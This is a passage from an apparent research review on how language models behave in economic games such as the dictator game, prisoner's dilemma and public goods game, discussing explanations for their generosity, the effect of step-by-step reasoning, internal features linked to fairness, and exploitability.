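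One problem with that inference is the standard for greed. Under it, a greedy proposer opens by keeping at least 70 percent, and a greedy responder accepts only if it gets at least 60 percent. These figures are judgements based on earlier research about the ultimatum game. A proposer who wants as much money as possible may keep less than 70 percent for fear of rejection. A responder with the same goal should accept $3 in the last round, because rejecting it means getting nothing, but under this standard that is $3 short of the 60 percent minimum.

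When both players are greedy, they can meet the standard only if the proposer opens by keeping at least $7 and later agrees to keep $4 or less. If the proposer insists on more, the responder either rejects the deal or falls short of its own standard. Pairs of greedy players reached agreement in 93.7 percent of their games, so bargaining could explain some of the shortfall.

The selfless players are also hard to explain by generosity. If training had made the models more generous, that might restrain a greedy player but should help a selfless one. A tendency towards equal shares would restrain both. This tendency could come from raters or from pretraining text, and an experiment without base models can't distinguish these sources.

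The dictator game gives clearer evidence because the recipient cannot reject a selfish offer. The Llama model that Zhang and colleagues tested still gave money away when its prompt called it selfish, and gave only about half when the prompt called it generous. This also looks like a bias towards equal splits, with some resistance to selfishness.

### Raters and writers share the same norms

The raters who judge a model's answers learned what counts as considerate from much the same culture that produced its training text. They therefore often reward answers that the training text already makes likely, so both terms in the training formula push the model in the same direction. Even a generous base model would not settle which cause is responsible, because recent training text contains many chatbot answers, and a new base model could pick up the habits of older assistants from them.

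Fine-tuning might also change which part of its pretraining text a model draws on. Suppose a base model has learned both that people say a stranger should get half and that people usually give less. Fine-tuning could make it treat a question about what it would do as a question about what one should do. The model would then have learned the equal split in pretraining, but would give it as an answer only because of fine-tuning. Shapira and colleagues interpret their results similarly, suggesting that fine-tuning changes which patterns a model expresses without erasing the others.

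Researchers can learn more from cases where helpfulness and social norms conflict. When a model advises someone on how much to give a stranger, putting the user's interest first would mean recommending a small gift, while following an equal-split norm would mean recommending half. In Cook and colleagues' game, Mistral Small 3.2 was far less generous as an adviser than as a player, as one would expect if it put the user first. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 still recommended about half, which fits an equal-split norm better. Running the same comparison on their base versions would show whether that norm was present before fine-tuning.

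## Misjudged self-interest, misread rules and decision error

A language model could make altruistic choices without giving any weight to the other player's payoff. It might overestimate how generous people are and copy that level of generosity, misread the payoffs, default to an even split, or choose partly at random. All of these would count as excess altruism, because the term describes only the choice.

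### Overestimating how much people give

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions of 108 dictator game experiments from 12 countries. For each experiment, they had GPT-4 estimate how 1,000 people in that country would choose. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its errors are of historical interest, but few studies have measured so directly how well a model predicts the way people balance self-interest.

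In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6 percent on average and GPT-4 predicted 42.4 percent. Its prediction was too high in 74 of the 94. For 41 games, the researchers also knew how many people chose each amount:

| Amount given | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 predicted too few equal splits and far too many people who give everything. Those extra givers alone would raise the average by 13 points.

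In eight other experiments, dictators could also take money from the recipient. People took money on average, but GPT-4 predicted they would give some. In the remaining six experiments, dictators could transfer either everything or nothing, and only the verb describing the choice varied. When the verb was "steal", 29 percent of people refrained, while GPT-4 predicted 55 percent would. When it was "boost", 5 percent of people boosted the recipient, while GPT-4 predicted 36.8 percent would.

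The published version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability* (2025), has 106 sets of instructions and adds GPT-4o, which also overestimated altruism. Capraro and colleagues suggest that the overestimate may come from the training text or from later training on human feedback. These are also the two candidate explanations for the models' own generosity.

No one appears to have published the same test for models released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues' public goods games, in which the models underestimated the others' contributions when two committed altruists were in the group. But those models were predicting what other programs would contribute, so the result doesn't show what they would expect of people.

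People can forecast each other well, at least with some experience. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants expected a median contribution of 40.8 from the rest of their group, and the actual median was 41.0. They had feedback on the group's behaviour, while GPT-4 had only the instructions. The participants also thought they were expected to contribute 45.6. A forecaster who mistook what people should contribute for what they do contribute would therefore guess too high.

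### When a wrong forecast changes the choice

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses whose behaviour a model's answer represents. One possibility it considers is that each answer is a random draw from the whole human population. In that case, the model's choice is a forecast of what people would do. A model that followed GPT-4's forecasts would give about 12 percentage points more than people do, even if it had no concern for the recipient.

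Imitation is a plausible explanation when the prompt asks for it, as in Polachek and colleagues' games, where the models had to answer as if they were human. It explains other results less well. Most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested usually gave exactly half, but a model drawing its answers from a forecast like GPT-4's would give exactly half only about 16 percent of the time.

A wrong forecast can also matter if the model expects people to repay it. A self-interested player who overestimates other people's reciprocity will invest too much in a trust game, or contribute too much in the early rounds of a public goods game. But she should keep everything in a one-shot dictator game and defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whatever she expects of others. A conditional cooperator would still act on the forecast in a one-shot dilemma, but she cares about something besides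 her own payoff.

In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 once cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that the prompt presented as sharing between friends. GPT-4 wrote that it could not build a reputation because the situation would not recur, and gave this as a reason to cooperate, since there would be no chance to repair the friendship. Taken at face value, this rationale contains no sign that GPT-4 misunderstood the game or expected a return.

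### Tests of whether models read the payoffs

Some very large gifts may be mistakes, possibly including Llama 3.3 70B's offer of 92 percent. The simplest safeguard is a *comprehension check*, in which the researcher asks the model what each player would earn under various choices. A model can pass this check and still not use the information when it plays. In the collective-risk games described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the choice with the higher average payoff, but what they paid hardly depended on which choice that was.

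Researchers can also change the payoffs and see whether the choices change. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a partner who cooperates gains a player 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, depending on the version, and always lowers the partner's score by 3. Someone who valued the partner's points at 0.8 of her own, and expected the partner to cooperate, should cooperate when the gain is 1 or 2 points and defect when it is 3 or 4. Someone who ignored the payoffs would make the same choice in all four versions.

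In Huynh and colleagues' three-player public goods games, all three models contributed more as the multiplier rose. The base models in Liu and colleagues' experiments barely reacted to a similar change, so it is more plausible that they misread the rules.

Multiplying every payoff by the same number is a different test, because it leaves the incentives unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation still depends on the scale. This doesn't prove that the models misread the game, since people also behave differently when the stakes are higher.

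The same paper cautions that its checks of the game records confirm the scoring but don't show that the models understood the dilemma. In those records, a player's score correlated strongly with the opponent's cooperation (0.92) but hardly at all with the player's own (−0.015). A model that judged only by its past scores would therefore see little evidence that cooperating lowered its score. Burton-Chellew and West made a similar argument about people, so a human baseline may contain some confusion too.

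A simple learning program can also look cooperative without valuing anyone else's payoff. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a Roth–Erev learner, which tends to repeat choices that have paid off. It cooperated in 42 percent of rounds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, within the paper's human range of 20 to 50 percent. The language models all fell outside that range, cooperating either far more often or never, so slow learning is a poor explanation for their behaviour.

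### Games under other names

A model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its training text and repeat an answer found there. To make this less likely, researchers leave out the game's name and replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two choices GREEN and BROWN and included worked examples. For instance, a player who chose GREEN alongside three GREEN neighbours and one BROWN neighbour would earn 21. Llama 4 mostly cooperated less than people in this study, but its prompt also included an instruction to maximise its earnings, so the lower cooperation can't be attributed to the labels and examples alone.

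*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) labels the choices A0 and A1 and includes a version without numbers that only ranks the four outcomes by each player's preference. Cooperation in that version is harder to interpret as altruism, because if the ranking describes what the player wants, it should already include any concern for the other player. Cooperating would then be closer to a mistake.

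Changing the words can also change what players want. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* argues that a theory of choice should account for how language affects people's preferences, as well as for outcomes. In the human results for "boost" and "steal", for example, altruistic choices ranged from 5 to 29 percent even though the payoffs were identical. Wording may also have changed the preferences of the models that offered less in Cook and colleagues' currency trade.

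Answer labels can also create an apparent preference. In *General Social Agents* (2025), an unmodified model played several dictator games with two fixed options, "Left" and "Right". It chose "Right" in nearly every game, while people's choices were split in all but one. Swapping the labels would show whether the model was choosing based on how the money was divided or on the label.

### Half as a default, and choice at random

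Half is an easy answer to almost any question about dividing something. If a model gives half only for that reason, it should also divide 100 marbles equally between two boxes that belong to nobody.

Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence against such a general habit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They separated the model's internal activity into features and found those that differed most between a "generous" and a "selfish" prompt. Strengthening a combination of these features moved the model's gifts in the dictator game towards an equal split, and doing the reverse moved them towards zero. The same adjustments hardly affected its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so they didn't simply make the model produce larger or smaller numbers.

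The model also put only 16.4 percent of its money into a trust game when nobody adjusted its features, although it gave nearly half in the dictator game. A model that always answered "half", or picked amounts at random, would average about 50 percent in both games. The features could still represent a norm of equal sharing, which would explain why strengthening them moved gifts towards half.

Random choice can look very generous. Suppose a player has $100, cares nothing for the recipient and picks a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100 at random. She gives $50 on average, about $22 more than people do. Her best choice is to give nothing, so she can only err by giving more. For the same reason, mistakes by a self-interested player can only raise contributions in a one-shot public goods game.

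Her mistakes may also become less likely as they become more expensive. If the probability of a gift of g dollars is proportional to exp(−0.03g), she gives about $28 on average, the same as people do. But she gives nothing in only 3 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for people, and almost never gives exactly half.

The distribution of gifts can therefore reveal an error that the average hides. The fully random player gives exactly $50 about once in 100 games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half every time at three of the stakes Polachek and colleagues tested, so random choice can't explain those gifts.

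Another test is to reverse the incentive. When each contributed token returns more than one token to the contributor, she should contribute everything, and mistakes can only lower the amount. People contributed much less than everything in Burton-Chellew and West's games. If a model's apparent altruism came from random errors, the model should also contribute less than everything.

### Estimating preference and error together

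Most models are neither perfectly consistent nor completely random. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated preferences and errors at the same time for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. With the symbols renamed, their utility function is

U = {M[(1 − s)X + sY] − q|X − Y| + vE} / 10

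where X is the model's own payoff, Y is the other player's, and E is an environmental benefit or harm that the researchers attached to the choices. The altruism share, s, is 0 for a player who values only her own money and 0.5 for one who values both players' money equally. M, q and v are the weights on money, on the gap between the players and on the environment. M, v and the absolute value of q add up to 1, and a negative q means that the player likes being unequal.

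The error model then turns the utilities of n options into probabilities:

P(option) = (1 − ε) · exp(βU) / Σ exp(βU) + ε/n

The sum runs over all the options. A high *precision*, β, means the player nearly always picks the option with the highest utility, while β = 0 makes every option equally likely. The *lapse rate*, ε, is how often she ignores their utilities and picks at random.

To see how choices can separate these quantities, take a player who cares only about money and has an altruism share of 0.25. She can keep 10 tokens or give them up, in which case the other player gets k tokens for each one. Giving has the higher utility when k is above 3. These are the probabilities that she gives:

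| k | Precise (β = 10) | Imprecise (β = 2) | Precise, with 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 27% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 92% | 62% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 95% |

The value of k at which she gives half the time identifies her altruism. How quickly her choices change around that point identifies her precision, and the mistakes she still makes when one option is much better identify her lapses. Varying whether the other player is ahead or behind also helps to identify q, because someone who dislikes inequality will give up more to help a poorer player than a richer one.

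Abels and colleagues used 220 similar menus, including 50 budgets that varied how much giving cost. They also had the models play a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared-resource game for one to five rounds. The other player was a program, and the prompt disclosed its rule, so the models didn't need to guess what it would do. For the games, the researchers added parameters for short-sighted planning, less weight on later rounds and a habit of repeating the last choice.

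With no character in the prompt, all three models had an altruism share of about one half on the menus but close to zero in every game. The weight on inequality was near zero in both the menus and the games. Taken literally, the menu estimates describe a player who is indifferent between all ways of dividing a fixed sum, and who would therefore choose at random in the standard dictator game and give half on average. The researchers also first assumed that every altruism share from 0 to 1 was equally likely, so menu answers that contained no information about the share would also produce an estimate of one half.

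The estimates from the games are more convincing. When the prompt told the models to care only about the other player's money, the average estimate in the games rose to 0.93, so the method can detect altruism. The models also earned more for themselves in the final round than their menu answers predicted. Poor planning cannot fully explain the difference, because the models had no future rounds to plan for.

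These results suggest that the three language models could identify their own interest well enough to pursue it in a game, even though their answers to simple allocation questions looked generous. Errors still mattered, since behavioural models that left almost no room for them predicted new choices less well, even when the researchers could fit the preferences freely. Abels and colleagues caution that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors. They also used only one description of each game, and a different wording might have produced different estimates.

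An experiment that combined these tests could compare the explanations directly:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Overestimating people's generosity | The model's choices have the same distribution as its forecasts, and both change when the prompt supplies the correct human figures. |
| Expecting repayment | The model gives much less when nobody can repay it. |
| Misreading the payoffs | The model miscalculates what each player earns, and gives less after seeing worked examples. |
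| Defaulting to half | The model gives half whatever a token is worth to the recipient, and also splits things equally when nobody benefits. |
| Choosing at random | Gifts are scattered across the whole range, and the model contributes too little when contributing everything pays best. |
| Valuing the other player's payoff | The model calculates the payoffs correctly and gives more when each token is worth more to the recipient. |

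## What step-by-step reasoning does to generosity

Thinking for longer should make a model give less if it gives money away by mistake or because an even split is the easiest answer, but should make little difference if it values the other player's payoff. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute, and concluded that generosity is often a first impulse that reflection suppresses. Later experiments had mixed results, partly because researchers can't easily control how much someone thinks. This is easier with language models, because a researcher can ask for more or fewer written steps before the answer.

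### The same games with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first tested GPT-4o in a one-round public goods game. Four players each hold 100 points and contribute all or nothing to a pool that is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets back half of her points, so contributing is worthwhile only if she values a point for another player at more than a third of a point for herself. The prompt gave no goal and described everything else, including future interaction, as uncertain.

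GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games when it answered in a single step. The rate fell below 40 percent with five or six written steps and was 33 percent with 15. In another version, asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again lowered the rate to about 41 percent.

The rate started at 96 percent and had almost no room to rise, so anything that made the answers more random would also have lowered it. But randomness would only bring it down to 50 percent, so randomness alone doesn't explain the drop to 33 percent. The result with reflection is less clear, because an instruction to reconsider may imply that the first answer was wrong.

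Li and Shirado then compared models with and without reasoning in five families, with 100 games per model. Each cell gives the figure without reasoning, followed by the figure with it:

| Family | Gift in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
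| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50% → 10% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

Every figure is lower with reasoning, although DeepSeek's fall from 3 to 0 percent in the prisoner's dilemma could be chance. In the dictator game, reasoning removed much of the excess altruism, but four of the five reasoning versions still gave about as much as the human average of 28 percent, or more. In the prisoner's dilemma, where people cooperate about 37 percent of the time, every reasoning version except Claude's cooperated less than people.

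o1 gave nothing in 16 of its 100 dictator games. Its average gift, and the spread around it, are what one would expect if it gave exactly half in the other 84. Reasoning did not make o1 shave a little off each gift. It usually kept to the equal split and sometimes abandoned it entirely, which is closer to how a group of people behaves.

GPT-4o and o1 are separate models, as are DeepSeek-V3 and R1, so the training within each pair may differ in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 30B allow a closer comparison because reasoning can be turned on or off in the same model. With reasoning on, Claude barely changed its choices in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, while Qwen stopped cooperating altogether. The effect of step-by-step reasoning on cooperation evidently depends on the model.

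The cooperative choice was also always "Option A", and Li and Shirado acknowledge that the order of the options may have mattered. If reasoning weakens a habit of picking the first option, cooperation would fall for a reason unrelated to generosity. Gifts also fell in all five families in the dictator game, which has no lettered options, but usually by much less than cooperation did.

### Punishment and mixed groups

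Li and Shirado also tested whether models would give up points to punish a partner. In one game, a model gives 50 points to a partner who gives nothing back. It can then spend 6 points to take 30 from that partner. All five reasoning versions punished less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. o1 punished in 4 percent of games, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4o, and Qwen punished in 57 percent with reasoning and 96 percent without it.

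Reasoning had mixed effects in two other games. In one, the model watched one player take points from another and could pay to punish the taker. In the other, it stated the lowest offer it would accept in an ultimatum game. With reasoning, DeepSeek and Claude became somewhat tougher in both games, while the other three model families became more lenient. Punishment doesn't meet the earlier definition of altruism because it makes nobody richer at the time, but it can help a group sustain cooperation. Li and Shirado describe o1 as withdrawing from efforts to help others, which is different from hostility.

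A ten-round public goods game with four players tested how step-by-step reasoning affects a group. A group whose members always contribute gains 4,000 points in total. Groups of four GPT-4o copies gained 3,932 on average, and groups of four o1 copies gained 740.

When two copies of GPT-4o played with two copies of o1, 57.5 percent of first choices were cooperative, but the rate later settled below 50 percent. GPT-4o cooperated less after playing with o1, and o1 cooperated somewhat more after playing with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset the drop. At least in the early rounds, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in these mixed groups by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. That advantage shrank as GPT-4o contributed less, and players in all-GPT-4o groups did better.

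### Free-riding when players can choose to be punished

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, choosing between two groups each round. Members of one group could spend tokens to reward or punish each other, while members of the other could not. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Players started each round with 20 tokens and could contribute to their group's pool, which grew by 60 percent before the members shared it equally. If all seven players joined the same group, a contributor got back only 0.23 tokens for each token contributed.

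The human figures come from a similar experiment by Gürerk and colleagues:

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | almost none by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
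| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

All five reasoning configurations contributed less on average than the four ordinary models, but only o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode more than half the time. o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about half of its tokens regardless of what happened, which looks more like following a fixed rule than calculating. o3-mini also contributed more at higher reasoning effort. However, its high-effort figure and o1-preview's figure each come from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that more reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation.

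Among the ordinary models, only Llama contributed as much as people did, so the other three showed no excess altruism. But the human baseline is high. Every model rewarded more than it punished, while people did the opposite, and the threat of losing three tokens to punishment gives a selfish player a reason to contribute.

The researchers had GPT-4o categorize the models' written reasons. The four ordinary models, whose contributions held up or grew, gave cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than o1-mini. o1-mini more often cited the game-theoretic equilibrium (by 32 points), the benefits of free-riding (by 28) and a wish to avoid complexity (by 27). The last reason suggests that it may have avoided the group with sanctions because the rules were difficult.

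These differences do little to explain the choices, because a model that contributes nothing will almost inevitably write something about keeping its tokens. The content of the reasons is more informative. Llama justified a full contribution by saying it would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The claim about its own payoff is false unless other players respond with rewards, a possibility Llama went on to mention. o1-mini correctly wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in the group without sanctions. Some of the ordinary models' apparent generosity may therefore have come from miscalculating their payoffs.

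### Newer reasoning models

The reasoning models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and more recent ones don't follow the same pattern. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had two generations of models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against computer programs. The older models cooperated between 43 percent (GPT-4o) and 57 percent (Claude 3.5) of the time. The newer models, all with reasoning, cooperated between 52 percent (Gemini 3) and 57 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the time, with GPT-5.2 in between.

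The newer models cooperated 91 percent of the time with a program that always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, but only 18 percent of the time with one that took the larger share and cooperated just enough to give them a reason to cooperate. A self-interested player might do much the same, because mutual cooperation earns each player 5 points per round and mutual defection earns 3.

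The last round, when nobody can repay a favour, is a better test of altruism. A player who defects against a cooperative partner in that round gains 2 points, and the partner loses 3. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more when the pictures of the partner's face shown after each round had displayed cooperative emotions.

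Affonso's benchmark, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, has a similar split in the tenth and last round of its games. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped from above 54 percent in the ninth round to zero. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Cooperation fell in OpenAI's small models from 50 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 nano, but rose in Google's Flash models from 8 to 57 percent over a similar period. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 percent of rounds, and its "thinking" version in 26.5 percent.

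Cooperation can also collapse without reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds models could see, with reasoning switched off. In one game, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw one earlier round and 25 percent when it saw 80, while Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time regardless of how many rounds it saw. Without reasoning, the collapses also varied greatly from run to run.

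The effect that Li and Shirado found has therefore not held generally, at least in repeated games. Whether it holds for current models in one-round games is less certain, because the newer experiments all let players react to one another. De Melo and colleagues also note that their two generations of models differ in much more than reasoning, including training data and safety training. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but the main results leave out the games in which the older models explained theirs. They propose testing a single model with reasoning off, on, and at several levels in between.

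### Features for generosity inside a model

A model's written reasons don't reliably show what produced its choice, so Zhang and colleagues looked at the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the model processes a prompt, each of its 32 layers produces a long list of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning because many signals overlap in the list.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller system that learns to rewrite such a list as a combination of a few recognisable patterns, or *features*, from a very large set. For example, a feature might be active only when the text concerns equal shares. "Sparse" means that few features are active at any time.

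To find the relevant features, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama's activity under the "generous" and "selfish" dictator prompts described earlier. The prompts differed only in that word, and Llama gave 49.1 percent under the first and 22.1 percent under the second. The researchers kept features that consistently distinguished the two prompts, including in eight variations with other sums, synonyms or phrasing. The strongest 2,048 made up 0.024 percent of all features and were most common in the middle layers.

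Zhang and colleagues then sorted these features by the kind of task that activated them. They used 90 questions that required fairly direct judgements, such as whether a film review was positive, and 90 that required several steps, such as school mathematics problems. Among the features active often enough to classify, they labelled the one third most skewed towards the direct questions "System 1" and the one third most skewed towards the multi-step questions "System 2", after psychologists' terms for intuition and deliberation.

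A feature can accompany a generous answer without helping to cause it. *Activation patching* tests for this by copying a feature's activity from one run of the model into another while the prompt stays the same. Zhang and colleagues ran the "generous" prompt, replaced the activity of the selected features with their values from the "selfish" run, and recorded how the gift changed:

| Features replaced | Fall in average gift |
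|---|---|
| Deliberation-linked | 10.3 points |
| Intuition-linked | 1.0 points |
| Random choice from the unclassified features | 0.6 points |

The prompts themselves produced a 27-point difference, so the deliberation-linked features alone accounted for more than a third of it. The reverse replacement, from the "generous" run into the "selfish" one, raised gifts in a similar pattern.

*Steering* doesn't require a second run at the time of the test. Zhang and colleagues combined the differences between the two original runs into one direction for each layer, f, and added a multiple of it to the model's activity, h:

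h′ = h + αf.

A positive α pushes the model towards the "generous" pattern, and a negative α towards the "selfish" one. Llama's investment in the trust game rose from 16.4 percent without steering to 43.2 percent with α = 1, and fell to 2.8 percent with α = −1, although the researchers had derived the steering direction from the dictator game alone. Trust is not quite the same as altruism, but the same direction also shifted ultimatum offers and public goods contributions as expected, which suggests that Llama uses some of the same internal mechanisms in all these games.

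### Fairness features and selfish reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also checked which words each feature made more likely. Among the features related to strategy, about a third promoted words about fairness, such as "split" and "equal", and two thirds promoted words about self-interest, such as "zero" and "minimal". The fairness features were mostly in the deliberation-linked group, while the self-interest features were spread across both groups. They suggest that fairness may depend on deliberation that overrides selfish impulses, which is nearly the opposite of what Li and Shirado concluded from the behaviour of reasoning models.

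The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Llama did not reason step by step in these experiments. "Deliberation-linked" means only that a feature was relatively active when Llama read questions that require several steps. School mathematics problems often involve splitting things into equal shares, so a feature for "equal" could be labelled this way without having anything to do with weighing a moral choice. Zhang and colleagues caution that the labels are descriptive and don't imply human-like deliberation.

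The patching result also doesn't show whether deliberation makes a model more or less generous. Replacing the deliberation-linked features lowered the gift when the new values came from the "selfish" run and raised it when they came from the "generous" run. Those features carry much of the difference between the two prompts, but a model that reasons at length could use them to give more or less. Connecting the two lines of research would require tracking the same kinds of features in a reasoning model as it writes its steps, to see whether the fairness features weaken before a selfish choice.

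### Why reasoning might lower giving

One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out the payoffs. The best evidence comes from the "harmony game", a version of the game in which cooperating always gives a player the highest payoff. In the experiments of de Melo and colleagues, the older models cooperated in this game only about 60 percent of the time, and the newer ones always did. GPT-4o defected in one case because both players had defected before and it seemed safer to continue. A model that makes such mistakes will sometimes cooperate by mistake in a real dilemma too. According to *SODE* (2026), reasoning models in repeated games often calculated the expected payoff of a single round and defected, even though this lost them later cooperation. Their calculations were correct for that round but left out the effect on later ones.

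But better arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. The dictator game requires almost no calculation, since every point given away is a point lost, yet reasoning lowered gifts in all five model families that Li and Shirado tested. Calculating how many points the giver would lose also doesn't determine whether to give.

Reasoning may instead change how the model interprets its task. Li and Shirado did not tell GPT-4o in their prompt to earn as much as possible. When GPT-4o wrote out five steps in one game, it began by clarifying the objective and ended by considering uncertainty and maximising self-interest. A player given a description of points and options may infer that the aim is to score highly, and a model that writes down an objective is more likely to act on it. Without that step, the model may answer like the polite assistant it was trained to be.

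This explanation fits the dictator results and predicts that reasoning models will be sensitive to small hints about the goal. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28 percent under Li and Shirado's neutral prompt, but nothing in the dictator games described earlier, where the instructions pointed out that giving the minimum would leave the proposer with the most. In *SODE*, reframing the game in the prompt kept a reasoning model's cooperation with generous partners high and more stable than in the baseline, but made little difference to an ordinary fine-tuned model. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that inducing sadness raised dictator gifts in all the reasoning models it tested, as it does in people, but had weaker and less consistent effects on models without reasoning. The effect of sadness suggests that reasoning does not simply make models disregard everything except the payoffs.

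A third explanation is that developers train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and the textbook answer to a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and Shirado make the related point that some techniques for machine reasoning grew out of efforts to beat human experts at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They suggest that models might approach games in which everyone can gain the same way.

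The effect can occur without training of this kind, because GPT-4o's contributions fell from 96 to 33 percent when the prompt asked for more steps. Such training also doesn't always produce the effect, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game. But when de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' reasoning, those models still did better in the harmony game than the previous generation, so part of the improvement probably came from training and not from the steps written during the game.

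Of the three, a change in the inferred goal explains the most results, including the differences between prompts. It is also easy to test by telling a model to maximise its own points in one version and the group's in another, then running each version with and without reasoning. If reasoning mainly fills in a missing goal, it should lower cooperation when the prompt states no goal and make far less difference when the goal is to maximise the group's total. If reasoning still lowers cooperation with the group goal, something other than a change in the inferred goal must be the cause.

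## Whether cooperative models can be exploited

In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, o1 kept its points while GPT-4o contributed, and o1 earned more for a while. An agent's *exploitability* is how much an opponent can gain at its expense by playing against its known habits. It depends most on what the agent does after someone has taken advantage of it, so generosity alone doesn't make an agent exploitable.

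### What retaliation is worth

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Two players who cooperate for ten rounds earn 30 each. The table shows how three habits fare against a constant defector, and against an opponent who knows the habit and plays as profitably as possible:

| Agent's habit | Agent and constant defector earn | Opponent's best play | Agent and best opponent earn |
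|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 and 50 | always defect | 0 and 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 and 14 | defect only in round 10 | 27 and 32 |
| Always defect | 10 and 10 | always defect | 10 and 10 |

A *tit-for-tat* player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against a constant defector, it loses the first round and then defects in every later round. Compared with steady cooperation, even the best-informed opponent gains only 2 points against tit-for-tat, which loses 3. The same opponent gains 20 points against an unconditional cooperator, who loses 30.

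But the first two habits look identical when the partner cooperates, so a high cooperation rate among copies of one model provides almost no evidence of how exploitable the model is.

The opponent gets away with defecting in round 10 because there is no round 11. If the players don't know which round is the last, the threat of retaliation can prevent even that. Let δ be the chance of another round after each one, and suppose the agent responds to a single defection by defecting forever. An opponent who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − δ) in total. One who defects now gets 5, and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

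3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Permanent retaliation sharply lowers both players' scores if one defects by mistake. If two players use this strategy and one defects by mistake in the first round, each ends the ten rounds with 13 points. Two tit-for-tat players would take turns retaliating after the same mistake and end with 25 each.

### How models respond to defection

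Early models differed widely in how easily they could be exploited. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana and colleagues (2024) varied how often the opponent defected in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated when the opponent defected less than 30 percent of the time, which an opponent could exploit. Llama 3 was mostly uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* by Akata and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single defection. All these models are now several generations old. The newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested fall between these extremes, since they usually cooperated with a generous program but seldom with a greedy one.

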